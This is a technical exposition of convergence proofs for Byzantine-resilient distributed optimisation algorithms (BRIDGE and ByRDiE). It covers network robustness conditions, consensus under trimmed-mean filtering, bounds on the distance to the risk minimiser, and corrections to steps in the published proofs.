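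Robustness is also hard to check. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) proves that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete when r is 2 or more. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore do it for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not expect. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) gives a version of the exhaustive method, which tries every set of two or more nodes and every way to split it in two. There are about 1.7 billion cases for 20 nodes and about 4 · 10²³ for 50. *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) introduced an alternative, which expresses the largest possible r as the solution of an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. General-purpose solvers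 can often skip most of the cases in such a problem, but they are not guaranteed to.

The hardness result does not carry over directly to BRIDGE, because BRIDGE's condition differs from robustness. Four fully connected nodes with b = 1 satisfy BRIDGE's condition but are 2-robust, not 3-robust. A robustness test can therefore confirm that a network is suitable but cannot show that it is unsuitable.

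Engineers who can choose the network may avoid the problem by building it node by node, starting with 3b + 1 fully connected nodes and giving each new node at least 2b + 1 incoming links from existing ones. Removing up to b Byzantine nodes and b further links leaves at least one of these incoming links, so the old source component still reaches the new node. The condition therefore holds at every size, and engineers don't need to check it.

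### Why repeated averaging brings the nodes together

Without gradient steps, the honest values after several iterations are the starting values multiplied by a product of matrices:

Φ(t, t₀) = Y(t) Y(t−1) ⋯ Y(t₀).

Node j's value after iteration t is a weighted average of the honest values before iteration t₀, and row j of this product lists the weights. If all the rows become identical, all honest nodes hold the same value.

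Honest nodes' values move closer together when their updates put weight on the same old value. Suppose every honest node's new value gives a weight of at least γ to the same old value x. Each new value is then γx plus (1 − γ) times some average of old values. The γx term is the same for every node, so the new values can differ by at most (1 − γ) times the old spread, the distance between the largest and smallest honest values.

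Vaidya measures this with a coefficient λ. The overlap of two rows of a matrix is the sum, over all columns, of the smaller of their two weights, and λ is one minus the smallest overlap of any two rows. In the table above, rows A and D overlap least, by 0 + 1/5 + 1/3 + 2/15 = 2/3, so λ = 1/3 and the spread must shrink to a third or less of its previous value. It shrinks from 7 to 1.67, a little under a quarter. In a product of several matrices, the difference between the rows is at most the product of the matrices' λ's. If every λ stays below a fixed number smaller than one, this difference tends to zero as more matrices are multiplied.

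In a sparse network, a single Y(t) may contain two rows that do not overlap, with λ = 1. Vaidya therefore groups the iterations into blocks of ν = ψr, where ψ is the number of reduced graphs. Each iteration corresponds to at least one reduced graph, so by the pigeonhole principle some reduced graph occurs at least r times in the block. Let k be a node in that graph's source component. Each time the graph occurs, k's value from the start of the block spreads at least one link further. The iterations in between cannot undo this, because each node always gives weight to its own value. No path needs more than r − 1 links, so by the end of the block every honest node has a weight of at least β^ν on k's starting value.

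Each block thus multiplies the spread by at most 1 − β^ν, which is less than one. The node k may be a different one in every block, and the attacker may change tactics at any time, but the factor stays the same. After infinitely many blocks, all the rows are identical:

Φ(t, t₀) → 1 α(t₀)ᵀ as t → ∞,

where 1 is a column of ones and α(t₀) is a list of non-negative weights, one per honest node, that sum to one. The rows cannot keep drifting together, because each further multiplication only averages the entries within a column, so the range of each column can only narrow.

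These mixing weights depend on t₀ and the attack, and the theorem does not give their values. Agreement requires only that they are the same for every node. Vaidya adds that the argument extends to messages with bounded delay, and to networks whose links change over time, provided these networks are jointly well enough connected.

### Adding the gradient steps

With the gradient steps included, applying the matrix equation repeatedly from iteration 0 gives

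Ω(t) = Φ(t−1, 0) Ω(0) − Σ ρ(τ) Φ(t−1, τ+1) g(τ), summed over τ from 0 to t − 1.

The last gradient step, τ = t − 1, has not gone through any averaging yet, so Φ is the identity matrix for that step. Each earlier step has gone through t − τ − 1 rounds of averaging, so older steps have effects that are spread more evenly over the honest nodes.

To measure the remaining differences, the proof compares each node with the consensus sequence v(t), the value on which all honest nodes would settle if they stopped taking gradient steps at iteration t. In that case, the rows of every Φ in the formula would become identical, and

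v(t) = Σ αᵢ(0) wᵢ(0) − Σ ρ(τ) Σ αᵢ(τ+1) gᵢ(τ),

where i runs over the honest nodes and τ again runs from 0 to t − 1. No node ever computes v(t). It is a common reference point, and if every honest node approaches it, they approach each other.

Subtracting the two formulas leaves only the differences between the rows of Φ and their limits. Fang and colleagues take from earlier work by Su and Vaidya the bound that each such difference is at most μ^((t−t₀+1)/ν), with

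μ = 1 − 1/(2N_max − 2b + 1)^ν,

where N_max is the largest number of neighbours of any honest node. If C_w bounds the initial values and L bounds the gradients, this gives for each coordinate

|wⱼ(t) − v(t)| ≤ r C_w μ^(t/ν) + r L Σ ρ(τ) μ^((t−τ−1)/ν).

(The paper has t − τ + 1 in the last exponent, which changes the bound only by a constant factor.) The first term is what remains of the initial disagreement, and it decays to zero geometrically. The sum is harder to bound because it gains a new gradient step at every iteration, but one can split it at t/2. The steps from the first half may have been large, but at least about t/2 rounds of averaging have damped them since. The steps from the second half have been damped less, but each is at most ρ(t/2), and their damping factors sum to at most 1/(1 − μ^(1/ν)) for every t. Both halves therefore tend to zero.

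With ρ(t) of order 1/t, the second half eventually dominates, and the gap in each coordinate is of order ρ(t). Fang and colleagues combine the d coordinates into a distance of order √d · ρ(t), or √d/t. Yang and Bajwa have the same μ and rate for ByRDiE, where each coordinate follows the same kind of matrix equation. The factor √d is pessimistic for BRIDGE because it comes from allowing the gradient to be as large as L in every coordinate at once, whereas the paper assumes that L bounds the length of the whole gradient. Applying the triangle inequality to whole vectors removes the factor from the gradient term.

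As with ByRDiE, the argument does not require the nodes' samples to come from the same distribution, nor does it require convexity. The theorem of Fang and colleagues assumes only the network condition and gradients that are bounded and do not change too abruptly, and the derivation above uses only the bound on the gradients. The honest models would still converge to each other if every gradient were replaced by an arbitrary number between −L and L, or if each node had data for an unrelated task. The step sizes must tend to zero, but their sum need not be infinite. With a fixed step size, the bound on the disagreement between honest models would not shrink to zero.

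Taken literally, the bound on the gradients excludes some familiar losses. The thermometer loss ½(w − z)² has the gradient w − z, which grows without limit as w moves away from z. Fang and colleagues handle such cases by arguing that the models stay within a bounded region, where the gradient is also bounded.

### How fast agreement comes

The rate √d · ρ(t) hides a constant, which one can work out for the five-node network. It has 81 reduced graphs and four honest nodes, so ν = 81 · 4 = 324. Each node has four neighbours, so 2N_max − 2b + 1 = 7 and

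μ = 1 − 7^(−324).

Since 7^(−324) is about 1.5 · 10^(−274), the bound guarantees only that the initial disagreement halves within about 1.5 · 10²⁷⁶ iterations. The damping factors in the gradient term add up to about 2 · 10²⁷⁶, which multiplies the step size. The bound proves that the nodes converge but gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. It also changes enormously with details of the definition. The 2019 version of *BRIDGE* removes "up to b" links at each node instead of exactly b, which makes 256 reduced graphs and ν = 1024. Vaidya's choice of β for this network is 1/12, which would replace the 7 with 12.

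The true speed can be calculated in this case. Let the honest values be x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₄, and let the Byzantine node send any value to each honest node. Checking the four honest nodes one by one shows that every new value, before the gradient step, lies between (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 and (x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/3. These limits are (x₄ − x₁)/3 apart, so one round of filtering shrinks the spread to a third or less, whatever the attacker does. With the values 2, 4, 5 and 9, all the new values lie between 11/3 and 6. The attacker can reach both limits at once by sending a very low value to node B and a very high one to node C, so a third is the worst case. After ten rounds without gradient steps, less than 1/59,000 of the original spread remains.

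Much of the gap between 10²⁷⁶ iterations and a single round comes from requiring the same reduced graph to occur repeatedly. The argument only needs the same node to be in the source component several times, even in different reduced graphs, because each time its old value reaches at least one new node. In the five-node network, at least three of the four honest nodes are in the source component in every round. Over three rounds, the four nodes fill at least nine places in the source component, so at least one node is there all three times and its value reaches the other three. A block of three rounds can therefore replace the block of 324. The guaranteed common weight rises from 7^(−324) to 7^(−3), or 1/343, and the spread halves within about 710 rounds. This bound is still far too cautious because it counts only the smallest possible weight at each link.

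A fully connected network is the most favourable case. In a sparse network, one round may not reduce the spread at all, because a node and all its neighbours may hold the highest value while another node and all its neighbours hold the lowest. The number of rounds needed to reduce the spread depends on how far values must travel and how many links along the way the attacker can neutralise.

With gradient steps, the five-node network behaves much as the rate suggests, but with a reasonable constant. The steps of two honest nodes can differ by at most 2Lρ(t) in each coordinate, so the spread D(t) satisfies

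D(t+1) ≤ D(t)/3 + 2Lρ(t).

With slowly shrinking steps, D(t) is eventually at most about 3Lρ(t). In the thermometer example with 100 readings per node, the four honest averages typically span about 0.2 degrees. If we replace 2L with that range in the same calculation and use ρ(t) = 1/(t + 2), the spread after 1,000 iterations is at most about 0.0003 degrees. By then the honest nodes agree almost perfectly, but their shared value typically differs from the true temperature by 0.05 degrees, even if the filter has weighted all their readings equally.

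## Splitting the distance to the risk minimiser into four parts

The honest nodes can agree on a model that has nothing to do with the data, so optimality has to be proved separately. Fang and colleagues show that the consensus sequence v(t) approaches w*. Every honest model approaches v(t), and therefore w* too.

### How the consensus sequence moves

The idea behind v(t) comes from work on networks without faults. *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects* (2008) analyses nodes that exchange rounded values and introduces a "stopped model" in which the nodes stop computing gradients and stop rounding after some time. Their values then converge to a common limit. Su and Vaidya adapted this to Byzantine nodes and models consisting of a single number.

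With a filter, the thought experiment needs some care. If the nodes really stopped taking gradient steps at iteration t, their later values would be different, the trimmed mean would discard different messages, and the attacker might react. The definition therefore has to keep the matrices Y(t), Y(t+1), … of the actual run and remove only the gradient steps. In one coordinate, the product of these matrices tends to a matrix whose rows all equal α(t), so

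v(t) = Σ αᵢ(t) wᵢ(t).

The consensus value is thus a weighted average of the current honest models. The weights depend on the matrices after iteration t, so they depend on what the attacker does later.

To find the update of v(t), note that α(t)ᵀ = α(t+1)ᵀ Y(t), because mixing from iteration t onwards means applying Y(t) once and then all the later matrices. Inserting the BRIDGE update Ω(t+1) = Y(t) Ω(t) − ρ(t) g(t) gives

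v(t+1) = α(t+1)ᵀ Ω(t+1) = α(t)ᵀ Ω(t) − ρ(t) α(t+1)ᵀ g(t) = v(t) − ρ(t) Σ αᵢ(t+1) gᵢ(t).

The filtering has dropped out, and only the gradients move v. For the whole model, write α_k(t) for the list of weights in coordinate k and α_ki(t) for its i-th entry. Then

v(t+1) = v(t) − ρ(t) g₁(t), where [g₁(t)]_k = Σ α_ki(t+1) [∇fᵢ(wᵢ(t))]_k, summed over the honest nodes i.

g₁ need not be the gradient of any function, even though the update looks like ordinary gradient descent. The weights change between iterations, and they differ between coordinates because the filter treats each coordinate separately. Suppose a model has two entries p and q, and two honest nodes have risks p² + pq + q² and p² + q². Their gradients are (2p + q, p + 2q) and (2p, 2q). If the first node has all the weight in the first coordinate and the second node has all the weight in the second, the combined direction is (2p +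 q, 2q). If this were the gradient of a function h, differentiating the first entry with respect to q and the second with respect to p would both give the mixed second derivative of h. The results are 1 and 0, so no such h exists.

One therefore cannot prove convergence by showing that v(t) descends some weighted average of the honest risks. But if all the data come from one distribution and N is large, every fᵢ has nearly the same gradient as the statistical risk F. Any mixture of these gradients' coordinates is then also close to ∇F. Fang and colleagues therefore compare each step of v(t) with a gradient step on F.

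### Two auxiliary points and four distances

The direction g₁ differs from ∇F(v(t)) in two ways. It uses empirical risks, and it evaluates each of them at a node's own model wᵢ(t), not at v(t). Two auxiliary points, which no node computes, separate these errors:

- u(t+1) = v(t) − ρ(t) g₂(t), where g₂ has the same weights as g₁ but takes every gradient at v(t): [g₂(t)]_k = Σ α_ki(t+1) [∇fᵢ(v(t))]_k.
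- x(t+1) = v(t) − ρ(t) ∇F(v(t)), an ideal gradient step on the statistical risk.

By the triangle inequality, for every honest node j,

‖w_j(t+1) − w*‖ ≤ a₁(t) + a₂(t) + a₃(t) + a₄(t+1).

The table gives the four distances. L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient, so moving the model by a distance s changes that gradient by at most L′s.

| Distance | Source of the error | Bound | Main assumptions | Status |
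|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁(t) = ‖x(t+1) − w*‖ | What remains after an ideal step | (1 − λρ(t)) ‖v(t) − w*‖ | Strong convexity, Lipschitz gradients, small steps | Deterministic |
| a₂(t) = ‖u(t+1) − x(t+1)‖ | Finitely many samples | ρ(t) C₂(N) | Independent samples from one distribution, bounded gradients | High probability |
| a₃(t) = ‖v(t+1) − u(t+1)‖ | Gradients taken at wᵢ(t) instead of v(t) | ρ(t) L′ a₄(t), up to a factor discussed below | Lipschitz gradients | Deterministic |
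| a₄(t) = largest ‖w_j(t) − v(t)‖ | Disagreement | Of order √d · ρ(t) | Network condition, bounded gradients | Deterministic |

C₂(N) bounds the sampling error of the mixed gradient. It is of order √(d log(2/δ)/N_eff), where N_eff is the effective sample size for the most uneven weights that occur and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound has to cover all iterations at once, as it does here, because separate failure probabilities for each iteration could add up to 1 over an infinite run. The samples are drawn only once, and if the bound holds for that draw, the rest of the argument is deterministic.

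One step of the thermometer example shows how large the distances are. Suppose ρ(t) = 0.1 and the true temperature is 20 degrees. Four honest nodes hold the models 20.8, 20.9, 21.1 and 21.2, and their average readings are 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2. Suppose also that v(t) = 21 and the weights for this step are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

- The ideal gradient is 21 − 20 = 1, so x(t+1) = 20.9 and a₁ = 0.9.
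- The weighted average of the readings is 20.1, so the gradient at v(t) is 0.9. This gives u(t+1) = 20.91 and a₂ = 0.01.
- The weighted average of the models is 21.07, so the gradient that actually moves v is 21.07 − 20.1 = 0.97. This gives v(t+1) = 20.903 and a₃ = 0.007.

The largest disagreement is a₄(t) = 0.2, and L′ is 1, so the bound on a₃ is 0.02.

### Where agreement enters

The proof of optimality uses agreement in two of the four distances. The last distance, a₄(t+1), extends the result from v to the individual nodes, and a₃ is small only if the nodes compute their gradients close to v(t). The network condition is also needed to define v(t), which exists only because that condition guarantees that the rows of the matrix products become identical.

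Suppose the honest models stayed a distance A away from v forever. Each step would then add an error of up to ρ(t) L′A to v, on top of the sampling error ρ(t) C₂(N), while strong convexity would reduce the distance to w* by λρ(t) ‖v(t) − w*‖. These effects balance when v is (C₂(N) + L′A)/λ from w*, and the individual models could be a further A away. Disagreement would therefore add up to (1 + L′/λ)A to their distance from w*. The condition number L′/λ is large when the risk is much steeper in some directions than in others.

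Agreement alone does not bound a₁ or a₂. Strong convexity bounds a₁ because it makes the ideal step go towards w*, and the common distribution bounds a₂ because it makes the honest gradients resemble ∇F.

### Solving the recursion

Write D(t) = ‖v(t) − w*‖. The first three bounds combine to

D(t+1) ≤ (1 − λρ(t)) D(t) + ρ(t) C₂(N) + ρ(t) L′ a₄(t).

With ρ(t) = 1/(λ(t + t₀)), the factor in front of D(t) is (t + t₀ − 1)/(t + t₀). Multiplying both sides by t + t₀ gives

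(t + t₀) D(t+1) ≤ (t + t₀ − 1) D(t) + C₂(N)/λ + (L′/λ) a₄(t).

The left side is the first term on the right with t replaced by t + 1. Adding up the inequalities from iteration 0 to t therefore cancels everything in between, and after division by t + t₀,

D(t+1) ≤ (t₀ − 1)/(t + t₀) · D(0) + (t + 1)/(t + t₀) · C₂(N)/λ + L′/(λ(t + t₀)) · [a₄(0) + … + a₄(t)].

The initial error decays as 1/t. The disagreement a₄ is of order 1/t, so its sum grows like log t and the last term decays as (log t)/t. The middle term tends to C₂(N)/λ, which more iterations cannot reduce. Adding a₄(t+1) gives the bound for the individual nodes without changing the rate.

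Fang and colleagues reach the same result by multiplying out the contraction factors. They prove that for any ε > C₂(N)/λ, every honest model eventually stays within ε of w*, with probability at least 1 − δ. Since F has a Lipschitz gradient that vanishes at w*, the excess risk F(w) − F(w*) is at most (L′/2) ‖w − w*‖². The limiting bound on the distance, C₂(N)/λ, is of order 1/√N, so the limiting bound on the excess risk is of order 1/N.

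In the five-node network with 100 readings per thermometer, suppose the four honest nodes start at 0 and use ρ(t) = 1/(t + 2). After 1,000 iterations, the initial error contributes about 0.02 degrees, as it does for a node that trains alone. The disagreement term adds at most about 0.002 degrees when the bound is calculated from this network's true speed of agreement. The sampling error is typically 0.05 degrees if the four nodes have equal weight, and about 0.14 degrees if the least accurate node has all the weight.

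The thermometer example shows that the floor is a real error, not an artefact of the proof. If the weights stay constant, v(t) converges to the weighted average of the nodes' readings, and the distance from that average to 20 degrees is exactly the sampling error. The step size doesn't matter here either, because the pull towards w* and the sampling error are both proportional to ρ(t).

The logarithm, however, comes from the choice of step size. If the steps are twice as large, ρ(t) = 2/(λ(t + t₀)), with t₀ large enough to keep the first steps small, the contraction is stronger and the disagreement term decreases as 1/t.

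The published constants are much less useful than the rate, because they contain the enormous sum of damping factors from the agreement proof.

### Why the recursion follows v and not the nodes

The 2019 version of *BRIDGE* uses the same four distances but applies the recursion directly to a node's model w_j. At every iteration, it moves from w_j to v, takes the step, and moves back to w_j, which gives

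‖w_j(t+1) − w*‖ ≤ √(1 − λρ(t)) ‖w_j(t) − w*‖ + a₂(t) + a₃(t) + 2a₄(t).

This inequality is too weak to prove convergence. The term 2a₄(t) is of order 1/t, and the contraction removes only a fraction of the distance of order 1/t, so the two balance at a positive distance. The bound therefore does not tend to zero, even with infinitely many samples. The revised version keeps the recursion in terms of v. There, a₄ enters each step only through a₃, where the factor ρ(t) reduces it to order 1/t², and the full a₄ appears only once, at the end.

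The 2019 version also omits the factor ρ(t) from a₂ and a₃, although both points come from steps of length proportional to ρ(t). Without this factor, a₂ would add the same amount of sampling error at every iteration while the contraction weakened, so the bound would grow in proportion to t.

Yang and Bajwa prove convergence without this inequality. In an appendix, they show that for large N and t the statistical risk at v(t) decreases at every iteration as long as its gradient exceeds a small threshold. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the risk would fall without limit if the gradient stayed above the threshold. The risk is bounded below, so the gradient cannot stay above it. By convexity, a small gradient implies a small excess risk. This argument gives no convergence rate. The paper infers a sublinear rate from the inequality, but the inequality does not imply that rate.

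The square root alone roughly halves the contraction for small steps, since √(1 − λρ) is about 1 − λρ/2. In a recursion for v with ρ(t) = 1/(λ(t + t₀)), the initial error would then decay only as 1/√t, and the floor would double to 2C₂(N)/λ. The revised version's rate depends on the sharper factor 1 − λρ.

### Errors that change only the constants

Fang and colleagues derive the sharper factor through an incorrect intermediate step. They first bound a₁ by (1 − L′ρ(t)) ‖v(t) − w*‖ and then replace L′ by the smaller λ. The first bound can fail because an ideal gradient step may shrink the distance by much less than it requires. For example, F(p, q) = ½(p² + 10q²) has λ = 1 and L′ = 10. With a step size of 0.05, a step from (1, 0) leads to (0.95, 0), but the first bound would require a distance of at most 0.5. The factor 1 − L′ρ applies in the steepest direction and 1 − λρ in the flattest, so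 only 1 − λρ holds for every starting point. The final bound is still correct as long as the step size is at most 2/(λ + L′).

The condition on t₀ should change accordingly. The paper requires t₀ ≥ L/λ, where L bounds the size of the gradient, but L/λ cannot be the right quantity because it is a distance (in degrees, for the thermometers) and t₀ is a pure number. Requiring t₀ ≥ L′/λ instead makes the first step at most 1/L′, which is small enough. If t₀ is smaller, the step sizes still fall below the limit after finitely many iterations, and the recursion can start from there with the same rate and floor.

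The bound a₃ ≤ ρ(t) L′ a₄(t) holds if the weights are the same in every coordinate, because g₂ − g₁ is then a weighted average of vectors of length at most L′ a₄(t). If the weights differ between coordinates, g₂ − g₁ can be longer than L′ a₄(t). Suppose the gradient of node 1 changes by (s, 0) between w₁ and v, and that of node 2 changes by (0, s) between w₂ and v. If node 1 has all the weight in the first coordinate and node 2 all the weight in the second, the combined change is (s, s), which has length √2 · s.

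In general, the squared length of g₂ − g₁ is at most the sum of the squared entries of all r vectors, or r times (L′ a₄(t))². It is also at most d times (L′ a₄(t))², since no single entry can exceed L′ a₄(t). The correct bound is therefore

a₃(t) ≤ √min(d, r) · ρ(t) L′ a₄(t).

For a network of 50 honest nodes, the extra factor is at most about 7, however large the model is. It multiplies only the term that decays as (log t)/t.

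Two slips in notation have no effect. The printed update of v(t) has the weights α_k(t), where the definition of v(t) gives α_k(t+1). The lemma also includes an extra division by t₀ in one of the constants, which does not appear in the proof.

### Bounded models

Like the thermometer loss, every λ-strongly convex function has a gradient that grows without limit, because the gradient's length at w is at least λ times the distance from w to the minimum. The proof therefore needs bounded models, so Fang and colleagues assume that all honest models stay within some distance Γ of w*. They call this assumption mild because Γ can be arbitrarily large.

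They also offer a justification. Their upper bound on ‖w_j(t+1) − w*‖, they argue, decreases with t, so its value after the first iteration limits the distance forever. But the disagreement term in this bound can rise before it falls. It is proportional to

(1/t₀ + 1/(t₀ + 1) + … + 1/(t₀ + t)) / (t₀ + t),

which for t₀ = 10 is 0.01 at t = 0 and about 0.04 at t = 17. This is easy to repair, since the expression never exceeds 1/t₀, and a somewhat larger Γ covers the increase.

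A more serious objection is that the argument is circular. The bound on the distance contains L, the largest gradient in the region, and L depends on the region's size. For the thermometer loss, doubling a large region nearly doubles L. Making N and t₀ so large that the terms with L become small compared with Γ removes the circularity. But with the constants from the agreement proof for the five-node network, t₀ would have to be at least of order 10²⁷⁶, and the initial error would not start to fade until t was larger than that.

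For models consisting of a single number, a direct argument avoids the problem. Let m_j be the minimum of f_j. The derivative of f_j at w_j equals h(w_j − m_j) for some h between λ and L′. Write s_j = 1/(|N_j| − 2b + 1) for the weight that node j gives its own value. The update then reads

w_j(t+1) = (s_j − ρ(t)h) w_j(t) + (the other honest values with their weights in Y(t)) + ρ(t)h · m_j.

The weights sum to one, and if ρ(t) ≤ s_j/L′, none of them is negative, so the new value lies within the range of the old honest values and m_j. Since the step sizes tend to zero, ρ(t) exceeds s_j/L′ in at most finitely many iterations, and the values can move only a finite distance in those iterations. The models therefore stay bounded whatever the attacker does.

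This argument does not extend to general vector models, because each entry of the gradient may depend on all the entries of the model. An alternative is to enforce the bound by constraining the model. Su and Vaidya, again for scalar models, restrict every node's estimate to a common constraint set and note that the gradients are bounded if the set is closed and bounded. Doing the same in BRIDGE would change the algorithm so that v(t) no longer moves by gradient steps alone, and the recursion would need another term.

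Only this point affects the conclusion. Without a bound on the models, neither the disagreement bound nor C₂(N) is finite. For vector models, the published convergence theorem therefore depends on the honest models staying in a bounded region, which the paper assumes but does not fully prove.

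## A proof that works one coordinate at a time

In the BRIDGE proof, the honest nodes approach agreement and optimality over the same iterations, and their remaining disagreement enters the optimality bound as an error. Yang and Bajwa's earlier algorithm, ByRDiE, lets the honest nodes settle one coordinate of the model before they start on the next. In the limiting case, they start each new coordinate in exact agreement, and the disagreement term disappears.

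### Two nested loops

All honest nodes start from the model 0. The outer loop goes through the coordinates k = 1, …, d again and again, and one full pass is a sweep. For each coordinate, an inner loop of T steps runs. In each step, every node broadcasts the k-th entry of its model, computes the trimmed mean of the entries it receives and its own, and moves against its own partial derivative:

[w_j]_k ← trimmed mean − ρ(s + t − 1) · ∂_k f_j(w_j).

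Here s is the sweep number, t counts the inner steps, and ∂_k f_j is the k-th entry of the gradient of f_j. The other d − 1 coordinates stay fixed until their turn. The step size shrinks during the inner loop and returns to ρ(s) at the next coordinate.

Yang and Bajwa analyse the two extremes, T → ∞ and T = 1, and expect their analysis to extend to the values in between with small changes. Nobody can run the algorithm with T → ∞, because the nodes would never reach the second coordinate, but this case describes the limit that long inner loops approach.

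### What a long inner loop achieves

With the other entries fixed and equal at all honest nodes, each empirical risk f_j becomes a convex function g_j(x) of a single number. Su and Vaidya proved that in this case, as T grows, the honest nodes agree on a value that minimises some weighted average Σ α_j g_j(x), and Yang and Bajwa rely on that theorem.

Once the nodes nearly agree, each step changes their consensus value v by about −ρ Σ α_j g_j′(v). The attacker can change the weights α_j at every step. But when v is a single number, the minimisers of all permitted weighted averages Σ α_j g_j form an interval, and outside that interval every permitted average decreases towards it. The gradient steps therefore move v to the interval, much as in Sundaram and Gharesifard's proof.

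Su and Vaidya also guarantee a minimum weight for at least b + 1 honest nodes. For the five-node network of the agreement proof, their formula gives a minimum of 6^(−1024), or about 10^(−797), which is too small to prevent a lopsided average in practice. The ByRDiE proof does not use this minimum and allows any weights.

Yang and Bajwa state the result in a slightly stronger form than its source supports. They say that each inner loop converges to one particular minimiser, but Su and Vaidya prove only that the honest values approach the interval. Inside it, the common value may keep moving forever, as in the five-node example of Sundaram and Gharesifard. The proof still works because, if the nodes stop after a long inner loop, their common value is close to the minimiser of some weighted average, and the rest of the proof covers all weights at once.

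### Why the scalar result does not extend to vectors

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why the scalar algorithms do not work directly on vectors. Vectors have no natural order, so a node cannot sort them. Also, minimising along each coordinate independently gives the wrong answer unless the problem splits into separate coordinates.

The interval argument also fails for vectors. For example, the risk p² + pq + q² has its minimum at (0, 0), and ½(p − 1)² + ½q² has its minimum at (1, 0), but their equally weighted average has its minimum at (3/8, −1/8), which is not on the line between them. As the weights vary, the minimiser follows a curve that bends away from this line, so the set of minimisers is not convex. From a point outside the set, there need not be a direction that leads closer to every point in it. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions*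 (2020) says that the extension to vectors was still largely open because it is difficult even to describe the region that contains the true minimiser.

The problem remains when the nodes solve the coordinates one at a time. Suppose the second risk has all the weight whenever the nodes update p, and the first has all the weight whenever they update q. From (0, 0), the nodes move to p = 1 and then to q = −½, and further sweeps change nothing. The nodes agree exactly after every coordinate update, but (1, −½) minimises no weighted average of the two risks, because the gradients there are (1.5, 0) and (0, −0.5), and no weighted average of them is zero.

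One response is to accept convergence to a region. The 2020 paper adds a second filter based on each received vector's distance from a common reference point. *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) develops this approach and guarantees such convergence without any statistical assumptions. However, the network may have to be very dense. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* describes a guarantee of this kind that requires a ((2d + 1)b + 1)-robust network. For d = 10 and b = 1, the network must be 22-robust, which takes at least 43 nodes. A smaller network can be split into two groups of at most 21 nodes each, so no node can have 22 neighbours in the other group.

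ByRDiE's network condition does not depend on d. Its proof instead assumes that all honest data come from one distribution, which rules out persistent conflicts like the one between the two risks above.

### From single coordinates to the whole model

Fix one subproblem, meaning one coordinate in one sweep. Let h(x) be the statistical risk F when the k-th entry is x and the other entries have their current common values. Let H(x) be the weighted average of the honest empirical risks that the nodes in effect minimise. Write x* for the minimiser of h and x̂ for that of H. If H and h differ by less than ε′/2 at every relevant x, then

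h(x̂) < H(x̂) + ε′/2 ≤ H(x*) + ε′/2 < h(x*) + ε′.

The value the nodes agree on therefore has nearly the lowest statistical risk achievable by changing this entry alone. Yang and Bajwa prove that with high probability this holds for all subproblems at once, however many sweeps the nodes make. A covering argument bounds H − h for every possible set of weights and every bounded model, so additional sweeps do not increase the probability of failure. With d and r fixed and logarithmic factors ignored, ε′ is of order 1/√N_eff, where N_eff is the effective sample size.

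The next step is to show that many nearly optimal coordinates add up to a nearly optimal model. Since the gradient of F is L′-Lipschitz, exact minimisation along coordinate k lowers F by at least (∂_k F)²/(2L′). The sampling error can cost up to ε′ of this gain:

F(before) − F(after) > (∂_k F)²/(2L′) − ε′.

For example, let F(p, q) = p² + pq + q². Exact minimisation sets p = −q/2 and then q = −p/2, so from (1, 1) the risk falls from 3 to 3/16 in one sweep and to 3/256 in the next. If sampling error shifts each update of p by +0.1 and each update of q by −0.1, the sweeps converge to (0.2, −0.2). Each subproblem is then within 0.01 of its minimum risk, but the whole model is 0.04 above its minimum, because an error in one coordinate shifts the best value of the other.

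Yang and Bajwa conclude that the risk falls by at least ε′ per sweep until it is within ε of the minimum, where ε is a constant multiple of ε′. The total fall cannot exceed F(0) − F(w*), so the number of sweeps is of order 1/ε. In their theorem, the excess risk of every honest node after s sweeps is, with high probability, below

max{ (F(0) − F(w*)) · (1 − sε/c), ε },

where the constant c depends on d and on bounds for the risk and the models.

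Two steps in the proof need repair. The proof bounds the square of each partial derivative by 4L′ε′, so the gradient has length at most 2√(dL′ε′), but the next line omits the square root over L′ε′. With the root restored, convexity alone gives an excess risk of order √ε′, and the number of sweeps rises to 1/ε². The proof also does not account for the fact that a subproblem with a small partial derivative can raise the risk by up to ε′ and so cancel progress made in another coordinate.

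The common regulariser (λ/2)‖w‖² provides strong convexity, which fixes both steps. Suppose the models before and after one sweep are a distance Δ apart.

- The sweep lowers the risk by at least λΔ²/4 − 2dε′, because along each coordinate the risk rises at least quadratically away from its minimum.
- After the sweep, each partial derivative is at most √(2L′ε′) + L′Δ. It was at most √(2L′ε′) when the nodes finished that coordinate, and their later moves changed it by at most L′Δ.
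- The excess risk is at most ‖∇F‖²/(2λ).

A sweep that hardly lowers the risk must therefore end near the minimum. With E_s for the excess risk after s sweeps and K = 4d(L′/λ)², the three bounds combine to

E_{s+1} ≤ [K · E_s + 2d(L′/λ + K) · ε′] / (1 + K).

The excess risk thus shrinks geometrically until it reaches a multiple of ε′, and the number of sweeps needed grows only like log(1/ε). The constants are loose. In the two-coordinate example K is 72, so the bound gives a factor of 72/73 per sweep, while the true factor without sampling error is 1/16.

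### One step per coordinate

With T = 1, the nodes take a single filtered step in one coordinate and move on to the next, so they no longer start each coordinate in exact agreement. The matrix argument for agreement still applies to each coordinate and shows that after s sweeps every honest model is within a distance of order √d · ρ(s) of a consensus model v(s).

To prove optimality, Yang and Bajwa follow an auxiliary point Q that changes from v(s) to v(s+1) one entry at a time. When entry k changes, Q moves by

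−ρ(s) Σ α_i ∂_k f_i(w_i).

As in the BRIDGE proof, this step differs from one on the statistical risk by a sampling error and a disagreement error, and agreement makes the disagreement error small compared with the step. The proof then applies, to one partial derivative at a time, the descent argument that Yang and Bajwa later reused in the appendix of the 2019 *BRIDGE* paper. Q therefore converges to w* in probability as the numbers of sweeps and samples both grow, and so does every honest model, but the proof does not establish a rate of convergence.

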